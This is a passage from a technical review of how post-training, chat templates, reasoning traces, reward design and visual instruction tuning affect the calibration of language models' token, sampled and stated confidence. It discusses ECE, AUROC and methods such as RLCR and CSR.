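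DPO can go further still when each pair of replies has only one judgement. Its loss for a pair is

$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

This loss keeps falling as the preferred reply's probability rises relative to the rejected reply's, so no finite ratio between the two minimises it. Only the length of training and the limits of the network stop the ratio from growing.

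Xiao and colleagues argue that the habit carries over from whole replies to multiple-choice questions, where the model concentrates its probability on one letter regardless of whether that letter is right. They support this with four tuned models that had an ECE between 0.14 and 0.20 on a mix of general, medical and science questions. The result fits the explanation but doesn't isolate it, because instruction tuning alone could also produce overconfident letters. The figures also can't show how common the problem is, since Xiao and colleagues chose these models partly for their poor calibration. They left out the official Llama 3.1 8B, which was reasonably well calibrated in their tests. (They also propose a fine-tuning remedy, which a later section covers.)

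### Six models before and after post-training

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) made the problem widely known. It compared the model's confidence with its accuracy on multiple-choice questions before and after post-training. The base model was well calibrated, but the model was clearly less so after RLHF. Outsiders couldn't repeat the comparison or examine the steps in between, because OpenAI didn't release the weights.

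Developers of open-weight models often publish both the base and the tuned version, which allows a more detailed test. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used six such pairs to separate the effect of post-training from the effect of the chat template. They call everything after pretraining "instruction tuning", so their results don't show which stage of post-training is responsible. Each model answered MMLU questions in three ways:

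- The base model received a plain prompt that ended with "Answer:".
- The tuned model received the same plain prompt.
- The tuned model received the question in the user's turn, with "Answer:" at the start of the assistant's turn.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned with template | ECE, base | ECE, tuned without template | ECE, tuned with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
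| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 13.1 points, from 0.06 to 0.19. The template raised accuracy by another 1.1 points and ECE by another 2.7. The Brier score, which also improves with accuracy, worsened by 6.5 points with post-training and by 1.5 more with the template, so the gain in accuracy didn't make up for the loss of calibration.

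Tuning raised ECE by widely different amounts across model families. ECE rose from 0.04 to 0.24 for Qwen3 4B and from 0.06 to 0.42 for Gemma 3 4B, but by only 0.05 for Llama 3.1 70B. Qwen3 4B had one of the lowest errors among the base models and one of the highest after tuning, so good calibration in a base model does not predict good calibration in the chat model built on it.

The smaller differences in the study may be due to chance, because it seems to have used few questions. Fifteen of its 18 accuracies are multiples of 1/285 after rounding, which suggests 285 questions, or five per MMLU subject. With that many questions and ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.05 by chance alone, so most of the base models may be almost perfectly calibrated. Post-training raised the ECE by far more than that in the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, so chance can't explain those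 increases. The effect of the template is too small to establish for any single model, although it went in the same direction in all six.

Nearly all of a chat model's post-training uses the template, which may explain why the template makes the effect slightly stronger. The prompts also differed a little in wording, so the template may not account for the whole difference.

### What an ECE of 0.42 implies

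According to the paper, these scores use the probabilities of all four options, but the reported values are too high for that. If Gemma 3 4B put nearly all its probability on the chosen letter, its ECE over all options could hardly exceed $(1 - 0.581)/2 = 0.21$, half the reported value. Spreading the probability more evenly would make the model less overconfident, so it can't explain the higher figure. The Brier score, averaged over four options, can't exceed 0.32 at this accuracy, whatever the probabilities are, but the reported score is 0.416.

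Scoring only the chosen letter explains both figures. If a model gives every answer a confidence close to 1, its ECE and Brier score are both close to its error rate. For Gemma 3 4B, the error rate is 0.419, the ECE 0.421 and the Brier score 0.416. The ECE can slightly exceed the error rate because the error rate is a strict upper limit only when a model is overconfident in every bin.

This reading could also resolve an apparent conflict with *Mind the Gap*, which reported an ECE of only 0.20 for the tuned Gemma 3 4B on MMLU. With four options per question, the error over all options is about half the error over only the chosen ones, so the two results agree if *Mind the Gap* scored every option. Differences in the prompts and the number of questions may also have contributed.

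Comparing each tuned model's ECE with its ceiling, which is 1 minus its accuracy, shows how little its confidence reflects its mistakes:

| Model, tuned with template | ECE | Ceiling | ECE as a share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.167 | 0.309 | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.109 | 0.207 | 53% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.242 | 0.270 | 89% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.137 | 0.168 | 82% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.421 | 0.419 | 101% |
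| Gemma 3 27B | 0.245 | 0.255 | 96% |

The larger model in each family has a much lower ECE, mostly because it is more accurate. Relative to the ceiling, ECE differs little between model sizes but a lot between families. The tuned Gemma 3 models give almost every answer a confidence near 1, so a user learns almost nothing from the value itself. Their scores could still rank answers if right ones tended to get 0.9999 and wrong ones 0.99, but the study doesn't report AUROC, which would measure this.

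### Higher confidence in the model's own answers

The chat template also affects P(True), because it marks who gave the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed the tuned models a question with an answer and asked whether the answer was correct. They put the answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's message. They used all four options for each question, so three quarters of the answers were wrong and many were not what the model would have chosen.

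All six models assigned a higher P(True) to the same answer when it appeared as their own. The increase averaged 16 percentage points and ranged from 7 for Qwen3 30B to 31 for Gemma 3 4B. The researchers call this an ownership bias. The bias was larger when the models stated their confidence as a percentage (18 points) or in words such as "somewhat high" (27 points).

Presenting the answer as the user's therefore reduces overconfidence, and it needs no further training. The table shows the average ECE of the six models:

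| Version | P(True) | Stated percentage | Stated in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.096 | 0.393 | 0.340 |
| Tuned model, answer shown as its own | 0.288 | 0.608 | 0.501 |
| Tuned model, answer shown as the user's | 0.190 | 0.429 | 0.240 |

For P(True), the change removed about half of the gap between base and tuned models. These errors aren't comparable with those for answer letters, because here the model judged each option separately and its four confidences didn't have to sum to 1. On average they summed to between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own, depending on the method, and to between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's. Both totals are too high, since only one option can be right. (A later section compares token and stated confidence, including a 2023 finding by Tian and colleagues that stated confidence can be better calibrated after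 RLHF.)

The benefit differs between models. For Llama 3.1 70B, the ECE of P(True) fell from 0.113 to 0.022, slightly below the base model's 0.027. For Qwen3 4B, average confidence dropped by 16 points but the ECE fell only from 0.214 to 0.212, so the model must now be underconfident about some answers and still overconfident about others.

Confidence was higher for both right and wrong answers when they were presented as the model's own rather than the user's. In plots of individual answers, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues generally saw no clear separation between right and wrong answers. The exception was a group of wrong answers with confidence near 0 when presented as the user's and up to 60% when presented as the model's own. Most of the improvement from using the user's turn may therefore come from lowering confidence for all answers, which helps any overconfident model. An AUROC for each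 version would show whether the user's turn also makes it easier to tell right answers from wrong ones.

The effect extends beyond multiple-choice questions. When answers were shown as the model's own, P(True) was on average 20 points higher on the mathematics problems of GSM8K, 9 points higher on TruthfulQA and 8 points higher on MMLU questions without listed options. The increase on GSM8K varied widely between models, from 36 or 37 points for Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 70B to 2 points for Gemma 3 27B. For GPT-5.2, the only commercial model in the study, P(True) rose by 8 points on MMLU, and the confidence it stated in words rose by 22 points.

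Sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to agree with the user, would have had the opposite effect, raising confidence in the user's answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having given an answer as a sign that the answer is likely. That would often be reasonable, because a model usually writes answers to which it gives a high probability, but it is misleading here because the researchers chose the answers. Part of the effect on stated confidence may simply come from the wording of those prompts, which referred to "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other.

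Ownership bias can't directly explain the template's effect on answer-letter probabilities, because researchers read those probabilities before the conversation contains any answer for the model to treat as its own.

### Which stage does the harm

To tell which training stage harms calibration, researchers need versions of the same model from before and after each stage. Two studies made this comparison and reached different conclusions. Zhu and colleagues found that instruction tuning worsened calibration and that RLHF did little further harm. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* found that a DPO model was clearly worse calibrated than the instruction-tuned model it was built on.

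Zhu and colleagues trained the original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model for three epochs (passes through the data) and compared two instruction datasets. Alpaca has 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model generated from 175 tasks written by people. OpenAssistant is a collection of conversations written by volunteers, from which they took 11,000 examples. They sampled both datasets to the same size to make the comparison fair. They also compared training all the weights with training only a small adapter. They ran the same three tests they had used on the Pythia base models.

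Training all the weights on Alpaca harmed calibration the most in all three tests. Training on OpenAssistant did less harm, and on MMLU it improved calibration after the first epoch, possibly because the model had become better at following the format of the questions. Later epochs reversed the gain. With an adapter, further epochs often changed the ECE by only about 0.001. Accuracy stayed roughly stable, so the changes in ECE mainly reflect changes in confidence.

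Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to diversity. A plot of the replies by meaning showed tight clusters for Alpaca and a more even spread for OpenAssistant. They acknowledge that this explanation rests mostly on intuition, and the datasets also differ in who wrote the replies and in style. But the effect of repeated epochs fits the loss argument, because three passes through a small, repetitive dataset make overfitting likely. (Instruction tuning with images is the subject of a later section.)

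Zhu and colleagues applied RLHF to the model they had trained on Alpaca, using a reward model trained on replies ranked by GPT-4 rather than people. Three epochs of reinforcement learning didn't noticeably worsen the ECE. However, the preference training was mild. It changed only an adapter, and training only an adapter had also limited the damage in the instruction-tuning experiments. The learning rate was about a twentieth of the one used for instruction tuning with an adapter. In terms of the odds formula, the model may have stayed close to its reference. The model was also overconfident before RLHF, so its calibration had less room to get worse.

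Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, an instruction-tuned version, and a version with DPO on top of instruction tuning. The base and instruction-tuned versions were better calibrated than the DPO version. This fits their theory, which predicts calibration only after training with a proper loss and so gives no reason to expect it after DPO. Because the models already existed, the researchers couldn't vary the data or the length of training.

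The studies also measured different things:

| | Zhu and colleagues | Nakkiran and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | LLaMA 7B | Mistral 7B |
| Preference training | Reinforcement learning, adapter only | DPO |
| Confidence | Probability of one token | Share of 50 sampled replies with the same meaning |
| Questions | Ordinary text, names, MMLU | Mathematics, trivia, hard factual questions |
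| Error | ECE with ten bins | SmoothECE |

The choice of confidence measure could matter a lot. Preference training acts on whole replies, so it may make a model's sampled answers less varied without much changing the probabilities it gives to single tokens of ordinary text. Zhu and colleagues' tests might therefore miss damage to calibration that sampling would reveal. But this can't be the whole explanation, because DPO models are also overconfident in the probabilities they give to answer letters.

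The four models of Xiao and colleagues provide some evidence on letters. They describe one of them, Vicuna 7B, as a product of RLHF, but their appendix says it is Llama 2 fine-tuned on about 125,000 conversations that users had shared, which is instruction tuning. Another of their results supports the appendix. On a dataset of reply pairs, Vicuna gave the preferred reply a higher probability than the rejected one in only 23% of cases, against 71% to 75% for the three DPO models. Vicuna can therefore serve as a rough comparison for models with preference training:

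| Model | Last stage of training | ECE, mixed questions | Share of ceiling | ECE, school science | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | Instruction tuning | 0.142 | 25% | 0.085 | 18% |
| OLMo 2 7B | DPO | 0.156 | 41% | 0.133 | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | DPO | 0.195 | 52% | 0.121 | 55% |
| Mistral 7B | DPO | 0.201 | 55% | 0.132 | 54% |

Vicuna's ECE on the mixed questions is almost as high as OLMo 2's, but Vicuna got only 43% of them right, while OLMo 2 got 62%. Relative to the ceiling, the DPO models were considerably more overconfident on both sets of questions. The comparison is weak because the four models come from different base models and were trained on different instruction data. Still, it is consistent with the Mistral result of Nakkiran and colleagues and extends it to token confidence.

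The two studies are compatible if the intensity of training affects calibration more than the stage does. Zhu and colleagues show that instruction tuning can harm calibration when it repeats a small, uniform dataset, and that it does much less harm when the data are varied or the weights can change only a little. Their RLHF result shows that mild preference training may leave calibration unchanged, but it does not show the same for stronger training. A direct test would take one base model through both stages with all weights trainable, vary $\beta$ and the number of epochs, and measure token and sampled confidence on the same questions.

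## Token confidence when the model reasons before answering

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. These steps usually determine the answer, so the answer token then gets a probability close to 1, whether or not the answer is right.

### Conditioning on the trace

Let $x$ be the question, $z$ a trace and $a$ the final answer. The softmax at the answer position gives $p(a \mid x, z)$, the probability of the answer after this particular trace. The model's full probability of giving that answer is a sum over all the traces it might have written:

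$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, z)$$

*Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) points out that an answer can have a high total probability because many traces support it, even if no single trace is likely. Averaging $p(a \mid x, z)$ over sampled traces estimates this total.

Suppose a model writes ten traces for a mathematics problem. Six end with the answer 12 and four with 15, and each gives its own answer a probability of 0.99. If the other four traces leave 0.01 for 12, the estimate is

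$$P(12 \mid x) \approx \frac{6 \times 0.99 + 4 \times 0.01}{10} = 0.60.$$

A user who receives a single reply sees a token confidence of 99%, although the model's distribution over answers is 60% for 12 and 40% for 15.

Averaging the answer-token scores of all ten replies doesn't reveal the disagreement either. Monte Carlo sequence entropy, the mean negative log probability of the sampled answers, is only $-\ln 0.99 = 0.01$ here, while the entropy over the two answers is 0.67 in the same units.

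Welch, Konuk and Smith (*The Cost of Reasoning*, 2026) call this effect implicit answer conditioning. They tested four instruction-tuned vision-language models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, with and without a prompt to reason first. Reasoning usually raised accuracy, but it made the answer-token scores worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. In one example, a model answered "3 inches" when the right answer was 2. Its confidence in the wrong answer rose sharply as the trace converged on it, and ended higher than without reasoning. The share of ten sampled answers that agreed with the majority remained a reliable confidence score with reasoning, and often improved.

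The comparison between prompts is good evidence that the trace causes the problem, because both prompts were given to a model with the same weights. Length doesn't explain the rise in confidence, since longer traces tended to have lower confidence. The effect was stronger in a version of Qwen3-VL trained to reason, but the difference in training may be part of the reason.

Answer-token probabilities can sometimes still rank correct answers above incorrect ones. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) averaged these probabilities for a 7-billion-parameter text model that they had trained to reason. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, the ECE was 0.36, almost the ceiling of 0.37 for the model's accuracy of 63%, but the AUROC of 0.72 was the highest of the confidence measures compared. On mathematics, a similarly trained model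 had an AUROC of only 0.52. The HotpotQA replies averaged only 92 tokens, and reasoning this short may leave more of the model's uncertainty unresolved until the answer token.

### Weak majorities in mathematics

Sampled confidence avoids the conditioning problem because each reply has its own trace, but it can still be miscalibrated. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* found that base models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on both mathematics datasets, GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2. On GSM8K, the most common of the 50 sampled answers was nearly always right, but it often had only a weak plurality.

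Suppose that on every question 30 of the 50 replies give the right answer and the other 20 scatter over different wrong ones. The sampled confidence is 0.60, but the most common answer is always right. Whether 0.60 is too low depends on which answer the user receives:

| Answer the user receives | Accuracy | Sampled confidence | Typical answer-token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reply chosen at random | 60% | 0.60 | 0.99 |
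| Most common of the 50 replies | 100% | 0.60 | 0.99 |

The same 0.60 confidence is correct for a single reply and far too low for the majority answer. So if two studies score different answers, one can report underconfidence after reasoning and the other overconfidence without contradicting each other.

The same base models were well calibrated when they answered mathematics questions directly, so the subject isn't the cause. This fits the theory, because a model that has to work through a problem usually can't predict its distribution of answers before it starts writing. The theory doesn't predict the direction of the error, though, and instruction-tuned models were underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2. One possible reason is that models more often repeat the same wrong answer on harder problems, so a large majority of a model's answers can agree and still be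 wrong.

### Confidence over the whole trace

Another approach is to score all the tokens in the trace, including those written before the model settled on an answer. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, define the confidence of the token at position $i$ from its $k$ most likely candidates:

$$C_i = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log p_i^{(j)}$$

The score is high when the alternatives are very unlikely. With three candidates, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give a score of 3.1, while 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give 1.1. This token confidence can be well above 1, so it isn't a probability.

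A closely related score is self-certainty, which *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (2025) uses to choose the best of several sampled replies. It measures how far the token distribution $p_i$ is from a uniform distribution $U$ over all $V$ tokens in the vocabulary:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U \,\|\, p_i) = -\frac{1}{V}\sum_{j=1}^{V} \log p_i^{(j)} - \log V$$

The first term is the token confidence with $k = V$ and the second is a constant, so the two scores differ only in how many unlikely tokens they include. Replacing the uniform distribution with token frequencies from a mathematics training set barely changed accuracy on that dataset's test questions but clearly lowered it on GSM8K.

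Both scores need a rule for combining the tokens of a trace. The simplest is the mean over the trace, but a long run of easy tokens can hide a short passage where the reasoning goes wrong. Fu and colleagues therefore average over a sliding window of $w$ tokens, typically 2,048, and take the least confident window of an $N$-token trace:

$$C_{\text{lowest}} = \min_{w \le t \le N}\; \frac{1}{w}\sum_{i=t-w+1}^{t} C_i$$

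They also tried the mean of the 10% least confident windows and the mean over the last 2,048 tokens, which they call tail confidence.

They used these scores to filter votes. For each problem, they drew 512 traces, kept the most confident 10% and took a vote weighted by confidence. The table shows the accuracy with tail confidence on two mathematics competitions from 2025:

| Model and test | One trace | Majority of 512 | Vote of the most confident 10% |
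|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 8B, AIME | 76.9% | 82.3% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3 32B, AIME | 71.7% | 80.1% | 80.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, AIME | 91.8% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek 8B, HMMT | 58.1% | 69.6% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3 32B, HMMT | 51.9% | 63.3% | 62.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, HMMT | 78.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

Any gain came almost entirely from discarding traces. Weighting all 512 votes by mean confidence changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points in any test. Each competition has 30 problems, so one problem equals 3.3 points. The rise from 97.0% to 99.9% equals less than one problem, while DeepSeek's gain on HMMT equals about four. Fu and colleagues averaged over 64 random draws of traces, which reduces sampling noise but not the uncertainty from having so few problems.

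A second version of the method saves computation by using 16 completed traces to set a confidence threshold, then stopping any later trace when the confidence of its current window falls below that threshold. With the stricter threshold, GPT-OSS 120B used 84.7% fewer tokens on AIME and was 97.9% accurate, compared with 97.1% for the full vote. The method also stops sampling once 95% of the vote weight supports one answer, so the reduction in tokens doesn't measure the value of the confidence score alone.

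*Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation* (2026) uses self-certainty during reasoning. At each step, the model generates several continuations and keeps the one with the highest average self-certainty. In several tests on Qwen and Llama models with two, four or eight samples, this method matched or beat majority voting at comparable compute.

### Trace confidence and length

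The confidence of a trace's least confident window may depend more on the trace's length than on its quality. Confidence drifts slowly as a model writes, so a longer trace is more likely to include a low stretch. Longer traces are also more often wrong, so a score that only measured length would still seem to detect errors.

Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, tested this with a reasoning model of 1.5 billion parameters. The model wrote 16 traces for each of 200 competition problems from MATH500 and 300 problems from GSM8K. The AUROCs below compare only right and wrong traces for the same problem:

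| Score | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Least confident window | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Length, shorter traces first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Least confident window, effect of length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Once the effect of length was removed, the score was no better than chance. A test within single traces supports the explanation. When the opening section of a MATH500 trace was extended from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, the confidence of its least confident window fell by 0.74. When Mallappa shuffled the tokens, which kept the same values but removed the slow drift, it fell by only 0.15.

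Token confidence drops sharply at words such as "Wait" and recovers over about 50 tokens. The dip has the same shape in correct and incorrect traces, but incorrect traces contain slightly more of these words, 6.7 per thousand tokens compared with 5.8 on MATH500.

Filtering by confidence did not consistently improve the vote, and stopping traces early was no better than sampling fewer of them. These results may not carry over to the experiments of Fu and colleagues, whose token counts imply about 26,000 tokens per trace for DeepSeek 8B on AIME. Mallappa's traces were much shorter, averaging 3,761 tokens on MATH500 and 2,081 on GSM8K. Many were shorter than one window, so their score was just the mean over the trace. Only 31 of the MATH500 problems had both right and wrong answers, so a modest effect beyond length remains possible there. Ranking by length needs no token probabilities and no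 extra computation, so any trace-level score should be required to outperform it.

How a score divides the trace also matters. In *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), the score from the least confident 10% of windows depended strongly on the window length. Even at its best setting, it ranked traces less well than a learned score based on confidences in the final part of each trace. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) instead uses the least likely 10% of tokens. Its rankings stayed almost the same when the mean log probability of the whole trace replaced this score (a correlation of 0.98), but changed more when answer agreement replaced it (0.80).

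### Choosing a trace and estimating its accuracy

Choosing among traces only requires ranking them within one question, but a calibrated confidence has to mean the same thing across questions. Suppose the right trace scores 12 and the wrong one 11 on an easy question, and the right trace scores 9 and the wrong one 8 on a hard question. Choosing the higher-scoring trace gives the right answer both times, but the wrong answer to the easy question scores higher than the right answer to the hard one. Accepting every answer that scores above 10 would therefore let in both the right and wrong answers to the easy question and neither answer to the hard one.

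Trace-level scores also aren't probabilities. A token confidence of 12 doesn't imply any particular accuracy, so ECE doesn't apply until someone fits a conversion to probabilities on questions with known answers. The gains in voting accuracy therefore don't show that the scores are calibrated. Selecting traces by confidence can't help if every trace is wrong. Fu and colleagues name high confidence on wrong traces as a key limitation, and use it to explain why strict filtering sometimes lowered the accuracy of GPT-OSS 120B.

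### What right-or-wrong rewards do

Developers often train reasoning models with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, giving a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Such a reward favours committing to the most likely answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the evidence makes A right with probability 0.6. If the model gives A with probability $p$, its expected reward is

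$$0.6\,p + 0.4\,(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.2\,p.$$

The reward rises linearly from 0.52 at $p = 0.6$ to 0.60 at $p = 1$, whereas pretraining's cross-entropy loss is lowest at $p = 0.6$. A penalty for moving away from the starting model would limit the change, but Damani and colleagues followed recent practice and trained without one.

They started from the base model Qwen2.5 7B and trained one version on HotpotQA and another on mathematics. The confidence in this table is the percentage the model stated when asked, not a token probability:

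| Test | Model | Accuracy | ECE | ECE ceiling | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Base | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA | Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Mathematics | Base | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Mathematics | Right-or-wrong reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Six other datasets | Base | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Six other datasets | Right-or-wrong reward, HotpotQA | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

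ECE fell on the two training tasks, but only because accuracy rose. After training, the models' stated confidence was almost full on everything, and their ECE was at or near the ceiling. The harm is clearer on the six other datasets, where accuracy hardly changed but ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

Right-or-wrong rewards seem to affect the calibration of sampled confidence less than that of stated confidence. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, trained three instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on HotpotQA without giving them the paragraphs. They computed confidence from the semantic entropy of 16 sampled answers. With a right-or-wrong reward, the average ECE over four datasets rose from 0.173 to 0.186 for Llama and from 0.201 to 0.206 for Mistral, and stayed at about 0.26 for Qwen. These models had already gone through post-training,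 so earlier stages may have caused much of the miscalibration. The evidence that such rewards harm calibration is therefore stronger for stated confidence than for sampled confidence. Neither comparison shows how much these rewards change answer-token probabilities.

### Adding a calibration term to the reward

Damani and colleagues propose a reward that also depends on the confidence $q$ the model states after its answer. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), an answer with outcome $o$, 1 if right and 0 if wrong, earns

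$$R = o - (q - o)^2.$$

The second term is the Brier score of a single answer. A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one with the same confidence earns −0.81. If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is highest when $q = p$, where it equals

$$p - p(1-p) = p^2.$$

Since $p^2$ grows with $p$, the best strategy is to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true chance of being right. Not every proper scoring rule has this property. If the logarithmic score replaces the Brier score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, gets an average reward of $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$, while a deliberately wrong answer stated with 0% confidence gets 0.

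RLCR greatly improved calibration and barely changed accuracy. On HotpotQA, the ECE was 0.03 rather than 0.37, and accuracy was 62.1% rather than 63.0%. On mathematics, the ECE was 0.10 rather than 0.26, and accuracy was almost unchanged at 72.7%. The stated confidence also became informative, with AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.67. A separate model trained to predict which answers were right had the same ECE on mathematics, 0.10, and a higher AUROC, 0.78, but this approach requires training and running a second model.

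RLCR also prompts the model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, but the reward improves calibration more than the analysis does. Without the analysis, the HotpotQA model still had an ECE of 0.09. Adding the analysis to the model with the right-or-wrong reward lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The gains were smaller on unfamiliar tasks. The ECE on the six other datasets was lower than with ordinary training (0.21 compared with 0.46) but still large, and the model sometimes stated high confidence in several contradictory answers.

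Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that training for accuracy and calibration together creates a conflict, because the gradient that raises accuracy can oppose the one that lowers calibration error. This doesn't contradict the RLCR result, which concerns the best possible strategy rather than how training reaches it. Their method separates the two objectives, and they report similar accuracy to ordinary training and better calibration in mathematics and programming.

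### Rewarding agreement between right answers

Calibration with Semantic Reward (CSR), the method of Yu and colleagues, requires no stated confidence. It rewards right answers for agreeing with other samples and wrong answers for disagreeing with them. If $\hat{p}_j$ is the share of the other samples with the same meaning as reply $j$, and $o_j$ is its outcome, the reward is

$$R_j = o_j + \lambda\bigl[o_j\,\hat{p}_j + (1-o_j)(1-\hat{p}_j)\bigr].$$

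In the example with ten traces, suppose 12 is right and $\lambda$ is 1. Each of the six right traces agrees with five of the other nine and gets a reward of $1 + 5/9 = 1.56$. Each of the four wrong traces agrees with three others and gets $1 - 3/9 = 0.67$. If the four wrong answers were all different, each would get 1. Training therefore makes wrong answers less consistent, which makes agreement a better sign of correctness.

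The table shows each method's average ECE over four datasets, with the AUROC in brackets:

| Model | Before training | Right-or-wrong reward | RLCR | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.173 (0.75) | 0.186 (0.77) | 0.163 (0.70) | 0.108 (0.83) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.259 (0.79) | 0.258 (0.78) | 0.199 (0.70) | 0.111 (0.87) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 (0.74) | 0.206 (0.75) | 0.184 (0.68) | 0.130 (0.80) |

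CSR had the best calibration and ranking for all three models, but the comparison with RLCR is uneven because RLCR's confidence came from one answer, while the other methods used 16 samples. The calibration results also depend on the confidence formula. Yu and colleagues use $e^{-\text{SE}}$, where SE is the semantic entropy in natural logarithms, which gives 0.51 for a 60/40 split instead of 0.60. When they fitted a classifier to the samples instead, CSR left Llama's ECE almost unchanged (0.029 before training and 0.031 after) but still raised its AUROC from 0.75 to 0.79, so better ranking is the more robust benefit.

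CSR raised Llama's accuracy on HotpotQA, the training task, from 19% to 27%, compared with 31% for the right-or-wrong reward. One possible reason, judging from the formula, is that on hard questions CSR can favour scattered wrong answers over a rare right one. Late in training, $\lambda$ reaches 1.2, so a right reply that no other sample shares earns 1, while an equally isolated wrong reply earns 1.2. The agreement term also can't replace the reward for correctness, since accuracy fell to about 3% when Yu and colleagues trained with agreement alone.

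These experiments used short factual answers with little or no reasoning. Qwen's 16 replies and their prompts totaled about 200 tokens per question. CSR still needs to be tested on long reasoning traces, where it may not work as well.

Three later proposals return to confidence reported by the model itself. *RL-ARC* (2026) trains on the confidence stated during the reasoning as well as for the final answer. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) first trains models to state a wider range of confidence values, because models that start out stating nearly the same confidence every time give reinforcement learning few alternatives to reward. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reserves two tokens and uses their relative probability as the confidence. Because this probability is a smooth function of the model's weights, training can adjust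 it directly to reduce the calibration loss, without the trial and error of reinforcement learning.

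## How visual training and the image itself affect token confidence

In a vision-language model, token confidence can change with the training that connects the image encoder to the language model, and with how much the image contributes to a particular answer. Visual training tends to move confidence from too low to slightly too high. The image often has less influence than a user would expect, and confidence can stay high even when the relevant part of the image is noisy or missing.

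### Before and after visual instruction tuning

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Uncertainty*, made an early systematic comparison of models before and after visual instruction tuning, which is further training on example questions and answers about images. They used two sizes of LLaVA 1.5, an open-weight model with two training stages. The first stage trains only the small network that converts image features into the language model's format. The second also trains the language model, on instructions about images. The third pair was Qwen-VL and its chat version. On MMBench, the results were:

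| Model | Accuracy, before | Confidence, before | ECE, before | Accuracy, after | Confidence, after | ECE, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 7B | 0.542 | 0.448 | 0.118 | 0.741 | 0.757 | 0.075 |
| LLaVA 13B | 0.636 | 0.423 | 0.235 | 0.741 | 0.836 | 0.101 |
| Qwen-VL | 0.742 | 0.604 | 0.137 | 0.762 | 0.755 | 0.079 |

ECE fell in all three pairs, but LLaVA 13B also went from underconfident to overconfident. Its mean confidence was 21 points below its accuracy before tuning and almost 10 points above it afterwards, while its ECE fell from 0.235 to 0.101.

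Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison on six more datasets. ECE fell in 12 of the 21 comparisons and rose in nine, so they concluded that visual tuning has no consistent effect on calibration. But in their figures, confidence rose in all 21. Mean confidence was below accuracy in 19 comparisons before tuning and above it in 17 afterward. On average, confidence went from 9 points below accuracy to 6 points above it. ECE ignores the direction of the error, so the same rise in confidence lowers ECE for a very underconfident model and raises it for a calibrated one.

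The harm is clearest on MathVerse, a set of math problems with diagrams, where ECE rose in all three pairs. LLaVA 13B's accuracy fell from 28.8% to 25.8%, while its mean confidence rose from 0.18 to 0.47.

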